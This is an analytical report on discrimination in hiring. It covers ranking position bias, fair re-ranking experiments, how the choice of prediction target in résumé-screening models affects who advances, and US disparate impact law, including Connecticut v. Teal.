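Participants chose 27% of their candidates from the bottom half when the page showed full profiles, and 22% when they had to click to see the details. Fabris and colleagues had expected the opposite, because full profiles mean more scrolling. Shorter lists and longer shortlists each seemed to raise the share from the bottom half by about three percentage points, although neither result was quite significant on this measure. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no clear difference.

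A candidate's position in the list can cause unfairness even when the screener has no prejudice. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a screener who scores candidates truthfully and reads them in an order unrelated to group. The screener can meet a quota for the protected group and still treat two similar candidates differently, because their positions affect whether the screener evaluates them and how accurately.

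### Why the mirror image gave a different result

Where position bias was high, the discriminatory ranking produced a disparity of 0.41 in favour of Europeans. The mirror-image ranking shifted exposure just as far the other way but still left a disparity of 0.02 in favour of Europeans. Where position bias was low, the two rankings produced disparities of 0.04 and 0.00, respectively.

Fabris and colleagues explain this by attention discrimination, in which recruiters look closely only at candidates who seem promising enough to be worth the time. A low place in the list and a foreign background both make a candidate seem less promising. Suppose a list has five European and five non-European candidates, and a recruiter opens European profiles down to sixth place but non-European profiles only down to second. If the Europeans come first, the recruiter opens only the five European profiles. If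 the non-Europeans come first, the recruiter opens two non-European profiles and one European profile. A recruiter who reads all ten profiles considers everyone, whatever the order.

However, the asymmetry arises mostly because the fitness ranking, the baseline for both comparisons, already had a disparity. Under high position bias, that disparity was 0.19. The discriminatory ranking raised it by 0.22, and the positive-action ranking lowered it by 0.17. Across all conditions, the increase was 0.10 and the decrease was 0.11. Positive action therefore changed the disparity about as much as discrimination did, but its effect went towards cancelling a disadvantage that already existed.

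A simple preference for Europeans would produce that pattern without any difference in attention. But a preference of constant strength should also show up where position bias is low, and there the disparity was small under every ranking (the averages imply about 0.05 for the fitness ranking). This supports the attention explanation, but Fabris and colleagues sorted the conditions into high and low bias after seeing which candidates people chose, so the two halves may contain different kinds of jobs. The paper also describes the split backwards. It labels choices from further down the list as high position bias, but the results fit the opposite reading, since the order of the list mattered a great deal in the "high" half and hardly at all in the other.

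Evidence from working recruiters is less favourable to the attention explanation. *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) tracked recruiters' clicks on a Swiss site. The data covered over 450,000 searches in 2017, in which recruiters saw 16.9 million profiles and opened 3.4 million, according to SNSF's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*. LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) reports that recruiters were up to 19% less likely to follow up with people from immigrant and ethnic minority backgrounds than with equally qualified people from the majority. But the study found no evidence that recruiters spent less time evaluating minority profiles. Attention could still differ when recruiters choose which profiles to open, since they left four out of five unopened.

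### Foreign employers and foreign schools

In the experiment by Fabris and colleagues, participants shortlisted non-European candidates less often than Europeans only when the candidates were recent migrants, whose employers and schools were in their countries of origin. Recent migrants made up half of the non-European candidates, and participants shortlisted 12% of them, compared with 17% of Europeans. The other half differed from Europeans only in their names, and participants shortlisted 18% of them. The two halves average 15%, which is 12% lower than the Europeans' rate and matches the average disparity across the three rankings.

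Some of this is due to wording rather than prejudice against foreign employers and schools. The researchers also gave recent migrants less common terms, such as "line operator" for a factory operative, because newcomers are less likely to know the usual ones. Raters who couldn't see names, employers or schools scored these candidates 3.04 on average and long-term residents 3.28, although the researchers had designed the two groups to be equally fit. The wording probably explains that difference, and it would also have pushed recent migrants down the fitness ranking. A platform could correct some of this by recognising synonyms.

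The lack of an effect from names is surprising, because correspondence studies often find one. Crowdworkers may be less prejudiced than employers, or more careful when they know someone is studying them. They also don't have to please a client who wants a new employee to fit in. Fabris and colleagues note that this pressure can lead recruiters to favour local candidates, so their experiment could understate discrimination in real shortlisting.

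The team watched 12 recruiters choose candidates for three jobs, then interviewed the recruiters. Most read from the top down. Some judged the rest of the list against a strong early candidate, which gives an advantage to whoever comes first. Four looked for people who already lived near the job, and one called relocation "risky and costly". Four said that neither the ranking nor demographics would affect their choice, while five said that a high rank strongly influences recruiters. Most thought the list was sorted by experience or matching skills, but it was sorted by an overall fitness score. The interviews make the explanations more plausible, but a sample of 12 people, some of them from the researchers' own networks, is too limited to establish how common these habits are.

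### The same ranking in different jobs

An earlier experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested the re-ranking method LinkedIn uses on candidates from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. They recruited 1,079 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online work. Each participant ranked their top four candidates for each of three tasks: moving house, staffing an event and shopping.

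Every list had seven men and three women. One group of participants saw TaskRabbit's order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Another saw a random order, and a third saw the re-ranked list, which put women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table shows women's share of the people chosen, which would be 30% if women and men were equally likely to be chosen.

| Task | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: re-ranked |
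|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking helped women in all three tasks. But a random order produced much of the same gain, so the main benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order. The researchers had also picked lists in which women ranked low, so the effect on a typical TaskRabbit search would probably be smaller.

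A ranking can look fair or unfair depending on how many of each employer's choices are counted. For event staffing, with TaskRabbit's order, women were 29.9% of the four people each employer chose, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0. They were 15.6% of first choices, a ratio of 0.43. An auditor who checked only the shortlist would find no disparity, even though women would be hired at less than half the rate of men if each employer hired its first choice.

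Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking is less effective where employers have a persistent gender preference, and give moving as the example. Their figures support a narrower claim. Women gained more in moving than in the other tasks, both among first choices (17 points) and among all four choices (5 points), but their share started so low that it was still the lowest of any task after re-ranking. If each position gets 80% of the attention of the one above it, the re-ranked list gave women 37% of the exposure, yet in moving they still received less than 30% of the choices.

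To separate the effect of gender from that of qualifications, the researchers repeated the experiment with every candidate's gender swapped, so that three men with the original women's records competed against seven women. With re-ranking, the men got 30.9% of the choices for moving, compared with 28.5% for the women with the same records. For event staffing, the men got 27.6%, compared with 32.4% for the women. Participants preferred men for moving and women for event staffing, so the same ranking led to different results depending on the job.

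The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates' qualifications. In one set of candidates, the women ranked last but had records much like the men's, and re-ranking raised their share of the four choices by nearly seven percentage points on average. In another, where the men had completed many more tasks, it raised women's share by about four points. Where women already had strong records and participants often chose them, it added about one point.

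Some participants had their own ideas about fairness. In about 12% of a sample of 100 long written answers, participants described trying to balance men and women, and some admitted favouring one group in one task and making up for it in another.

The design probably exaggerated the influence of ranking by telling participants that the algorithm considered how likely each person was to do the job well, which gave them a reason to trust the order. But it probably also understated that influence in another way, because all ten candidates fitted on one page, whereas a LinkedIn recruiter may never reach the second page of results.

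### Human and algorithmic recruiting at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about clients' vacancies. In 2023 Jobindex added a recommender that suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy before the recruiter starts searching. It learned from candidates' past positive and negative responses to recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares women's and men's chances with and without the recommender, using 58,765 vacancies and 1.35 million contacts over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

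Recruiters ignored the recommendations for 21,695 vacancies. For the other 37,070, they looked at the recommendations and then usually searched for more people themselves. The table shows women's rate divided by men's. Both rates are based on everyone with a CV available in the database.

| Stage | Recruiter ignored the recommendations | Recruiter used them: all candidates | Of these, from the recommended list | Of these, from later searches |
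|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Clicked | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The algorithm alone had a ratio of 0.64 across all 100 recommendations. If Jobindex had contacted the top recommendations for each vacancy, as many as its recruiters contacted, the ratio would have been 0.70. Manual recruiting did better than that, and combining it with the algorithm did best.

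In this case, measuring early would have exaggerated the gap. Kaya and Bogers use a ratio of 0.8 as a rough guide to what is acceptable, and manual recruiting falls below it on views (0.69) but passes on contacts (0.81). Once a recruiter had viewed a CV, then, a woman was roughly 17% more likely than a man to be contacted. The researchers suggest that recruiters become fairer as they look more carefully, perhaps because they want a diverse list. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, so recruiters could balance the list only by guessing candidates' gender. Alternatively, searches may have brought up more unsuitable men, whom recruiters then passed over.

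The finding that people and algorithm together are fairest is weakened because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. Suppose the database has equal numbers of women and men, and 10% of the people recruiters contact for mechanics' jobs and 90% of those they contact for nurses' jobs are women, with or without recommendations. If 60% of the contacts made without recommendations are for mechanics' jobs, 42% of the people contacted are women, and the ratio of women to men is 0.72. If contacts made with recommendations are split evenly between the two jobs, the ratio is 1.0. The recommendations would appear to have closed the gap, even though the share of women contacted for each job was the same. To rule this out, Jobindex could randomly choose the vacancies for which recruiters see recommendations.

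The mix of vacancies doesn't explain the whole gap between women and men. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, men had the higher contact rate in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 in childcare, where women hold most of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management. They did not report these categories separately for manual and assisted recruiting, which would have been a better test of the combination.

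Vacancies with a higher ratio of women to men had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign of a trade-off between balanced lists and positive replies. But about 71% of the people contacted never replied, and Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired.

The comparison also covers only gender. Kaya and Bogers (2025) surveyed 246 job seekers for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*. Of these, 30% reported unfair treatment while looking for work, and they most often suspected that their age was the cause.

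### From callback to job offer

Few studies can follow candidates past the first contact. Most correspondence studies record only callbacks, which are invitations to an interview. A few research teams have instead trained pairs of actors with equivalent qualifications and different ethnic backgrounds to apply for jobs and go to the interviews. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2020) combined all 12 field experiments on racial or ethnic discrimination that had recorded job offers, covering over 13,000 applications.

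*Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* reports that majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants. As impact ratios, these are 0.65 for callbacks and 0.41 for offers. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and employers call back 153 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants, then offer jobs to 49 and 20 of them. In that case, 32% of majority callbacks lead to an offer, but only 20% of minority callbacks do. The impact ratio for this later step is 0.62, close to the 0.65 for callbacks, so employers discriminated about as much after the callback as before it.

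An earlier draft by Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018), *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, gives two reasons to expect less discrimination at interview. The most prejudiced employers have already turned minority applicants away, and the rest now know more about each person, so they have less need to rely on stereotypes. On the other hand, an interview makes ethnicity more obvious than a name does, and the manager who makes the offer may not be the person who chose the interviewees. The results suggest that these effects roughly cancel out.

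A metric that stops at contact therefore misses much of the gap. A standard multiplier can't correct it, because in the published analysis the extra discrimination after the callback was only weakly correlated with discrimination before it (r = 0.21). In some of the studies in the 2018 draft, the two measures are far apart.

| Field experiment | Majority callback rate divided by minority rate | Majority offer rate divided by minority rate |
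|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Middle Eastern applicants | 2.05 | 1.89 |
| United States, African American applicants (1994 study) | 1.22 | 4.86 |
| United States, Hispanic applicants (1992 study) | 1.07 | 0.64 |

The Swedish employers discriminated far more than those in the 1994 American study when measured by callbacks, but less when measured by offers. The studies are small, with about 300 applications in each of the American ones, so chance may explain some of the reversal. Across all 12 studies, the draft reports a correlation of about 0.57 between discrimination in callbacks and in offers overall. Callbacks are therefore a reasonable guide to where discrimination is worse, but a poor one to its size.

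The estimates for offers also have problems. Actors know they are testing for discrimination, which might affect how they behave. Quillian and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing studies run by advocacy groups with the others. They found no significant difference, but 12 studies are too few to rule one out. In some experiments, neither actor continued unless both got a callback, so many interview outcomes are missing, which is an example of selective labels. Quillian and colleagues filled these in by assuming that employers who called back only one of the pair would have discriminated at interview as much as those who invited both. If the employers who called back only one would have discriminated more, the true gap is larger than estimated.

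These experiments concern race and ethnicity, so the later-stage ratio may differ for women at Jobindex. If it were also 0.62, Jobindex's contact ratio of 0.85 would fall to 0.53 by the job offer.

The same arithmetic applies to fair ranking. Suppose re-ranking raised the callback ratio for minority applicants from 0.65 to 1.0 and employers' behavior at interview stayed the same. The ratio for offers would rise from 0.41 to 0.62, a large improvement that still leaves a serious gap. The actual rise might be smaller, because the additional interviews would be with employers who had previously screened minority applicants out, and those employers may be more likely than others to reject them in person.

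## Résumé screening: how the prediction target changes who advances

Field experiments have found discrimination in both callbacks and job offers. Those decisions enter the training data of a model that predicts hires, but not of one that predicts clicks. Hires are closer than clicks to what job seekers want, but predicting them can also carry employers' prejudices into the ranking.

### Two companies with different targets

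*Model Fairness is Constrained by Decision Making Strategy Design*, a paper presented at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, simulates two companies deciding who should see their job ads. Company A shows its ads to people who resemble its previous applicants, to get as many clicks as possible. Company B uses performance data on its past hires to show its ads to people it expects to perform well.

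Company A's approach increased the imbalance between groups and lowered the performance of the people selected. It especially hurt high performers in the underrepresented group. Company B's approach changed neither the imbalance nor performance.

A feedback loop could explain company A's result. If 80 of its last 100 applicants were men, a model that looks for people similar to past applicants will tend to favor men. Fewer women then see the ad and apply, so the next model is trained on an even more male group.

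Company B's advantage would shrink if its managers underrated one group, or if it had hired too few people from that group to learn who succeeds. The companies also differ in both method and target, because company A matches people by similarity while company B predicts an outcome. A click model that accounted for each person's interests might do better than company A's.

### Why missing outcomes persist

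Company B has performance data only for the people it hired. This is the selective labels problem, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes as recurring and often overlooked.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a firm, and the firm would hire 10% of each group if it interviewed everyone. In the past it interviewed 200 people from group A and 10 from group B, which on average produces 20 hires from A and one from B.

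A common way to train a model is to count everyone who wasn't hired as a failure. The success rate is then 2% for A and 0.1% for B, a twentyfold gap that reflects only who got an interview. If the firm uses this model to choose interviewees, it will interview almost nobody from B, and next year's data will show the same gap.

Training only on people who had an interview avoids this error, because the expected success rate is 10% in both groups. But with only ten interviews in B, there is a 35% chance that none leads to a hire. The model would then estimate B's success rate at zero, the firm would stop interviewing B's applicants, and the estimate could stay wrong indefinitely because no new data would correct it. If two of the ten were hired instead, the model would overestimate B's success rate, the firm would interview more of B's applicants, and the estimate would soon fall to the true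 rate.

The firm could avoid this by ranking the groups by how high their true hiring rates could plausibly be, using the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That limit is 31% for B, with no hires in ten interviews, and 15% for A, with 20 hires in 200, so the firm would interview more people from B. If another 100 interviews led to ten hires, B's upper limit would fall to about 16%, close to A's. If they led to only two, it would fall to about 6%, and the firm would go back to favoring A.

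### Three models for one firm

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants from their résumés alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire, meaning an accepted offer. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

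The training data covered 2016 and 2017, when the firm interviewed 2,617 people and hired roughly 300. If the same share of those hires were Black or Hispanic, the models had fewer than about 15 such hires to learn from.

The researchers compared three models, all of which predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The simplest learned from the 2016–17 outcomes and then stayed fixed. An updating model added the outcomes of people it selected after every 100 applicants. The third also updated, but gave a bonus to applicants with characteristics that were rare in its training data:

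score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much those characteristics vary in the training data. Suppose the only characteristic is a degree that 5% of the 2,617 interviewees had. The bonus then adds 17 percentage points for someone with that degree and less than one point for everyone else. The bonus shrinks as the model gets more data. The real models used dozens of characteristics, including race, and Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average.

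Only a 2021 draft by Li and colleagues gives results for the fixed model. The table lists the two versions separately because their estimates differ. Hiring yield is the share of selected applicants whom the firm would hire after an interview.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share, 2021 draft | Hiring yield, 2021 draft | Black and Hispanic share, 2025 version | Hiring yield, 2025 version |
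|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Fixed model | 2% | 24% | – | – |
| Updating model | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

The updating model tripled the recruiters' yield but selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants. The impact ratio for interviews, which compares their selection rate with everyone else's, fell from 0.68 under the recruiters to 0.29. With the bonus, Black and Hispanic applicants had the higher selection rate, and the impact ratio for everyone else was 0.48. Asian applicants accounted for most of the lost places, as their share of interviewees fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43%.

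The share of women rose from 34% under the recruiters to 41% with the updating model and 38% with the bonus model, so the same prediction target helped one underrepresented group and hurt another.

Li and colleagues also retrained the models to predict offers instead of hires. The Black and Hispanic share fell to about 1% for the updating model and 15% for the model with the bonus. This is the study's cleanest comparison of targets because the firm, the applicants and the method stayed the same. The two targets differ only in whether the candidate accepted the offer, yet switching between them had a large effect. This may be because Black and Hispanic candidates accepted offers more often, but with so few successes the difference could also be noise.

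### Estimating hires among people nobody interviewed

The models' yields are estimates, because many of the people the models selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The first comparison covered only people the firm had interviewed, and each method picked the top half. The firm had hired 17% of the people picked only by the updating model and 7% of those picked only by a model that imitated the recruiters.

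Next, they reweighted the interviewees to resemble the people each model would have selected, which produced the yields in the table. Suppose recruiters interviewed 80 people of one type, of whom 5% got jobs, and 20 of another type, of whom 30% did. The recruiters' yield is 10%, but a model that would have interviewed 20 of the first type and 80 of the second has an estimated yield of 25%. This assumes that people without an interview would have done as well as interviewees with similar résumés, which is plausible here because recruiters never met applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't. But most of the 25% depends on the second type's 30% hiring rate, which is based on six hires, and an estimate for a rarely interviewed group can depend on even fewer.

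The third approach relied on the firm assigning applicants to recruiters at random. The people chosen by stricter recruiters were no more likely to get jobs than those chosen by more lenient ones, so recruiters don't seem to have spotted strengths that the data missed. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, 8.5% of those the updating model scored highly got jobs, compared with 5.6% of those it scored low. For the model with the bonus, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%.

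Neither difference is statistically significant if the estimates are independent, and both are much smaller than the gains in the table. The clearest result in this group is that Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of those with high scores from the updating model and 13.9% of those with low scores. The bonus seemed to reverse this pattern (9.8% of high scorers and 6.9% of low scorers), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

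The updates had a similar limitation, because a model could learn only from the people it selected whom the firm had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the firm had interviewed five, it got five outcomes. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates therefore lasted longer than it would have in a live system, which may have kept the bonuses high. A live trial would show whether the gain in Black and Hispanic interviewees and their hiring rate persist.

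### When a biased employer produces a favourable model

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on past decisions doesn't always reproduce their bias. Whether it does depends on the label and on whose outcomes the training data include.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, have identical résumés. Interviews reveal that 20 in each group are excellent, 40 are good and 40 are weak. Their chances of performing well in the job are 90%, 60% and 20%, respectively. The employer hires the excellent and good candidates from group A but only the excellent ones from group B.

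| What the model predicts | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good performance | People the employer hired | 70% | 90% |
| The decision to hire | All applicants | 60% | 20% |
| A hire who performs well, with everyone else counted as a failure | All applicants | 42% | 18% |
| True chance of performing well | All applicants | 50% | 50% |

The first model favours B because the employer held B to a higher standard, so the few who met it performed better. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models inherit the employer's bias.

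The reversal happens only if the employer uses information that the model lacks, and there is little sign of this at the résumé stage in the firm that Li and colleagues studied. It also requires unbiased performance records. If managers recognised all of A's good performers but fewer than 78% of B's, the first model would favour A as well. Even when the reversal happens, the model is wrong, because the two groups were equally able.

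### Learning from current employees

Some employers use resemblance to their existing staff as the prediction target. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include.

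Overall, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Some positions had larger gaps. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These gaps remained even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model.

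The target could contribute to the gaps, since current employees are people the employer already chose and who stayed. The games could also contribute. Bommasani and colleagues didn't compare targets, so their data can't separate the two effects.

### Several reasonable targets

Even an employer with unbiased records has to decide what counts as a good employee. For a sales job, it could predict sales, cooperation with colleagues or customer satisfaction. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to measure how much this choice matters. The researchers used hiring as an example but tested the method on health data, where a hospital had to choose the 3% of patients who most needed extra care.

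Researchers trained separate models to predict total healthcare costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. The groups of patients selected by the three models differed by less than five percentage points on most measures of need, but the Black share of those patients differed by more than ten points. A combination that put 95% of the weight on illnesses and 5% on total costs selected a high share of Black patients while doing reasonably well on all three outcomes.

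Changing the weights on the targets could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target changed it for about 1–2%. Under the paper's formulas, the second figure is a share of selected patients only, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

The choice of prediction target may affect hiring more or less than it affects healthcare. If two targets serve an employer about equally well but one selects far fewer people from some group, the employer can't defend that gap as necessary for accuracy. An applicant rejected under one reasonable target who would have advanced under another also has less reason to accept the rejection than someone who would have been rejected under all of them.

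### What changes when clicks give way to hires

The same change of target can help or harm a group. In the earlier funnel example, group B clicked less than group A but got just as many jobs, so switching the target from clicks to hires removes a gap that had nothing to do with who could get the job.

In the example where the groups clicked equally often but B got half as many jobs, switching from predicting clicks to predicting hires would make B's scores half as high as A's. If employers had rejected equally good applicants from B, the switch would add their discrimination to the ranking. B's members would then see fewer of these jobs, including those at employers who would have treated them fairly.

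On a large platform, switching from predicting clicks to predicting hires will often move bias from one set of jobs to another. A woman might see more engineering vacancies because her clicks had understated her chances of being hired, and fewer warehouse vacancies because managers there prefer men. The average gap between men and women could stay the same.

Changing the prediction target is more likely to help if the model learns only from people the employer accepted or rejected, and doesn't count everyone else as rejected. MUSE, the French recommender trained on hires, doesn't meet this condition, since most of its negative examples are jobs the person never applied for. The platform also needs enough outcomes from each group, which may require deliberately showing jobs to people the model is unsure about.

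Inconsistent employers can provide some of this evidence by accident. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a model in which biased but inconsistent recruiters sometimes choose people they would usually reject, and an algorithm learns from the results. If the recruiters are inconsistent enough, the algorithm can reduce even bias in how employers grade outcomes, but removing that bias completely requires extreme conditions.

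More data won't help if employers consistently reject good applicants from one group, because a hire model then learns their preference more accurately.

### Performance and retention

Employers want people who do the job well and stay, so a model could predict these outcomes instead of who gets hired. Both take longer to observe than a hire, and *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) points out that employers don't learn whether the people they turned down would have done the job well.

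Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, too few to build a reliable model, so they checked whether the existing scores were related to later performance. Among 180 hires with ratings, those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get a top rating. Scores from the models trained on hires had a weak positive relationship with ratings, but it wasn't statistically significant.

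This is only weak evidence that recruiters choose badly. Candidates with unusual résumés may have had to interview better to get hired, so the hires who least resembled the recruiters' usual choices could have been exceptionally good.

Ratings can also repeat the bias that a performance target is meant to avoid. Fabris and colleagues describe how stereotypes lower managers' evaluations of women and Black employees. Managers may also give higher ratings to people they get on well with, which disadvantages groups with few members in management.

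Retention depends less on a manager's opinion. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, the economist Mitchell Hoffman describes using how long people stayed in a job as one measure of their quality, alongside productivity where available. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied job tests at 15 firms with low-skilled service workers and found that managers who appeared to overrule the tests' recommendations made worse hires on average. How strongly this supports limiting managers' discretion depends on whether people who leave early are worse workers.

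Screening applicants by predicted retention can penalise them for how the employer treated earlier hires. Suppose a firm hires 100 men and 100 equally able women, and 20 of each leave within a year for better jobs. Another 15 women leave because of a hostile manager. A model trained on these records would give men an 80% chance of staying a year and women 65%. Both predictions are correct, but using them to choose applicants would penalise women for the manager's behaviour. If the firm knew why people had left, it could exclude departures from that manager's team when training the model.

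## Discrimination law: which stage of hiring is counted

An employer may have to justify a hiring screen in court, whether it is a retention model or a written test, if it rejects far more of one group than another. In the United States, the main federal law on this is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Courts recognise two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that excludes more of one group without a good enough reason. Disparate impact doesn't require proof of intent, so it is the more likely claim against an employer whose ranking model never received anyone's race or sex.

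### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

The disparate impact doctrine comes from a 1971 Supreme Court decision, Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). A claim has up to three steps. First, applicants show that a particular practice excludes their group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally useful practice with a smaller impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

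In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. A model that predicts clicks or replies to recruiters would be hard to defend by that standard, because answering messages quickly has little to do with nursing or driving.

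Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978 to help decide which differences in selection rates deserve attention. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and neither meeting nor missing the threshold settles whether an employer discriminated. A small employer can fall below 80% by chance, so analysts usually test for statistical significance as well.

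The guideline is easier to meet at steps that most people pass. If 95% of group A and 80% of group B get through a first screen, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.84, although B's members are four times as likely as A's to be rejected. Three such screens in a row would lower the ratio to 0.60, even though each one met the guideline.

### Connecticut v. Teal

The Supreme Court ruled on the opposite case in 1982, in which an employer failed the guideline at one step and more than made up for it at the next. The facts below come from the decision on FindLaw.

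In December 1978, Connecticut gave a written test to 329 candidates for supervisor jobs in its welfare department. Anyone who failed could not be promoted. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect on Black candidates, whose average score was 6.7 points below that of white candidates. Black candidates still passed at 68% of the rate for white candidates. Four Black employees who had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the test and sued.

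About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
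| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among everyone who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

In the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the state's lawyer concedes that one component of the process had an adverse impact. The state argued that the process as a whole had none, and that this "bottom line" should decide the case.

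The Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual" from practices that take away job opportunities. It held that the four employees were entitled to compete on criteria related to the job, and that promoting other Black candidates did not make up for denying them that chance. The majority didn't declare the test illegal, and Connecticut could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs. The majority also accepted that a balanced workforce can help an employer rebut a charge of intentional discrimination.

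Justice Powell's dissent argued that disparate impact is by definition a claim about groups. He reasoned that because the employees had relied on group pass rates, the state should have been free to answer with group promotion rates. Powell also warned that employers could avoid the ruling by folding the test into one overall decision and then promoting only a proportional number of Black candidates. With 46 promotions, Connecticut could have promoted seven Black candidates instead of 11 and still had nearly equal promotion rates.

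Powell's concern about the incentive was reasonable, but the dissent's rule would have left the four employees without a remedy even if the test had nothing to do with the job. Federal agencies had taken a middle position in their 1978 guidelines. They would not usually take action against an employer whose overall process had no adverse impact, but they said this policy didn't settle the law and individuals could still sue.

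### From a written test to a ranked list

After Teal, equal hire rates are not by themselves a defense to a discrimination claim about an earlier stage of hiring. If an employer's software rejects twice as many Black applicants as white ones, the employer can't defeat the claim just by showing that recruiters later made up the difference.

The ruling covers only barriers set by the employer, not every gap in the funnel. In an invented example at the start of this report, group B clicked on a vacancy less often than group A but got just as many jobs. If B's members saw the same vacancy and were less interested, nobody screened them out.

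Teal also applies less clearly to a ranking than to a test. The majority described the exam as a pass-fail barrier, whereas a ranked list doesn't formally reject anyone. In practice, if a recruiter reads only the first 25 of 200 results, the list works like a test that 12.5% of people pass. But the recruiter decides where to stop, and might read 50 next time.

Applicants also have difficulty identifying the practice to challenge. Since 1991, Title VII has required them to name the particular practice that caused the impact, unless they can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, in which case a court may treat the whole process as one practice. In LinkedIn's system-level framework, a gap can come partly from retrieval and partly from ranking weights. The company's engineers could test each part, but a rejected applicant couldn't without access to the system.

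### Pooling different jobs

Even at the same stage of hiring, an auditor's verdict can depend on the level at which they add up the results. Suppose two positions use the same screening tool.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position 2 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 2.1 |

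B does worse than A in each position but looks far better overall, because most of B's members applied for the position that was easier to get. An auditor who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that the tool was hurting A. If each group had split its applications evenly between the two positions, the pass rates would have been 50% for A and 35% for B, a ratio of 0.7.

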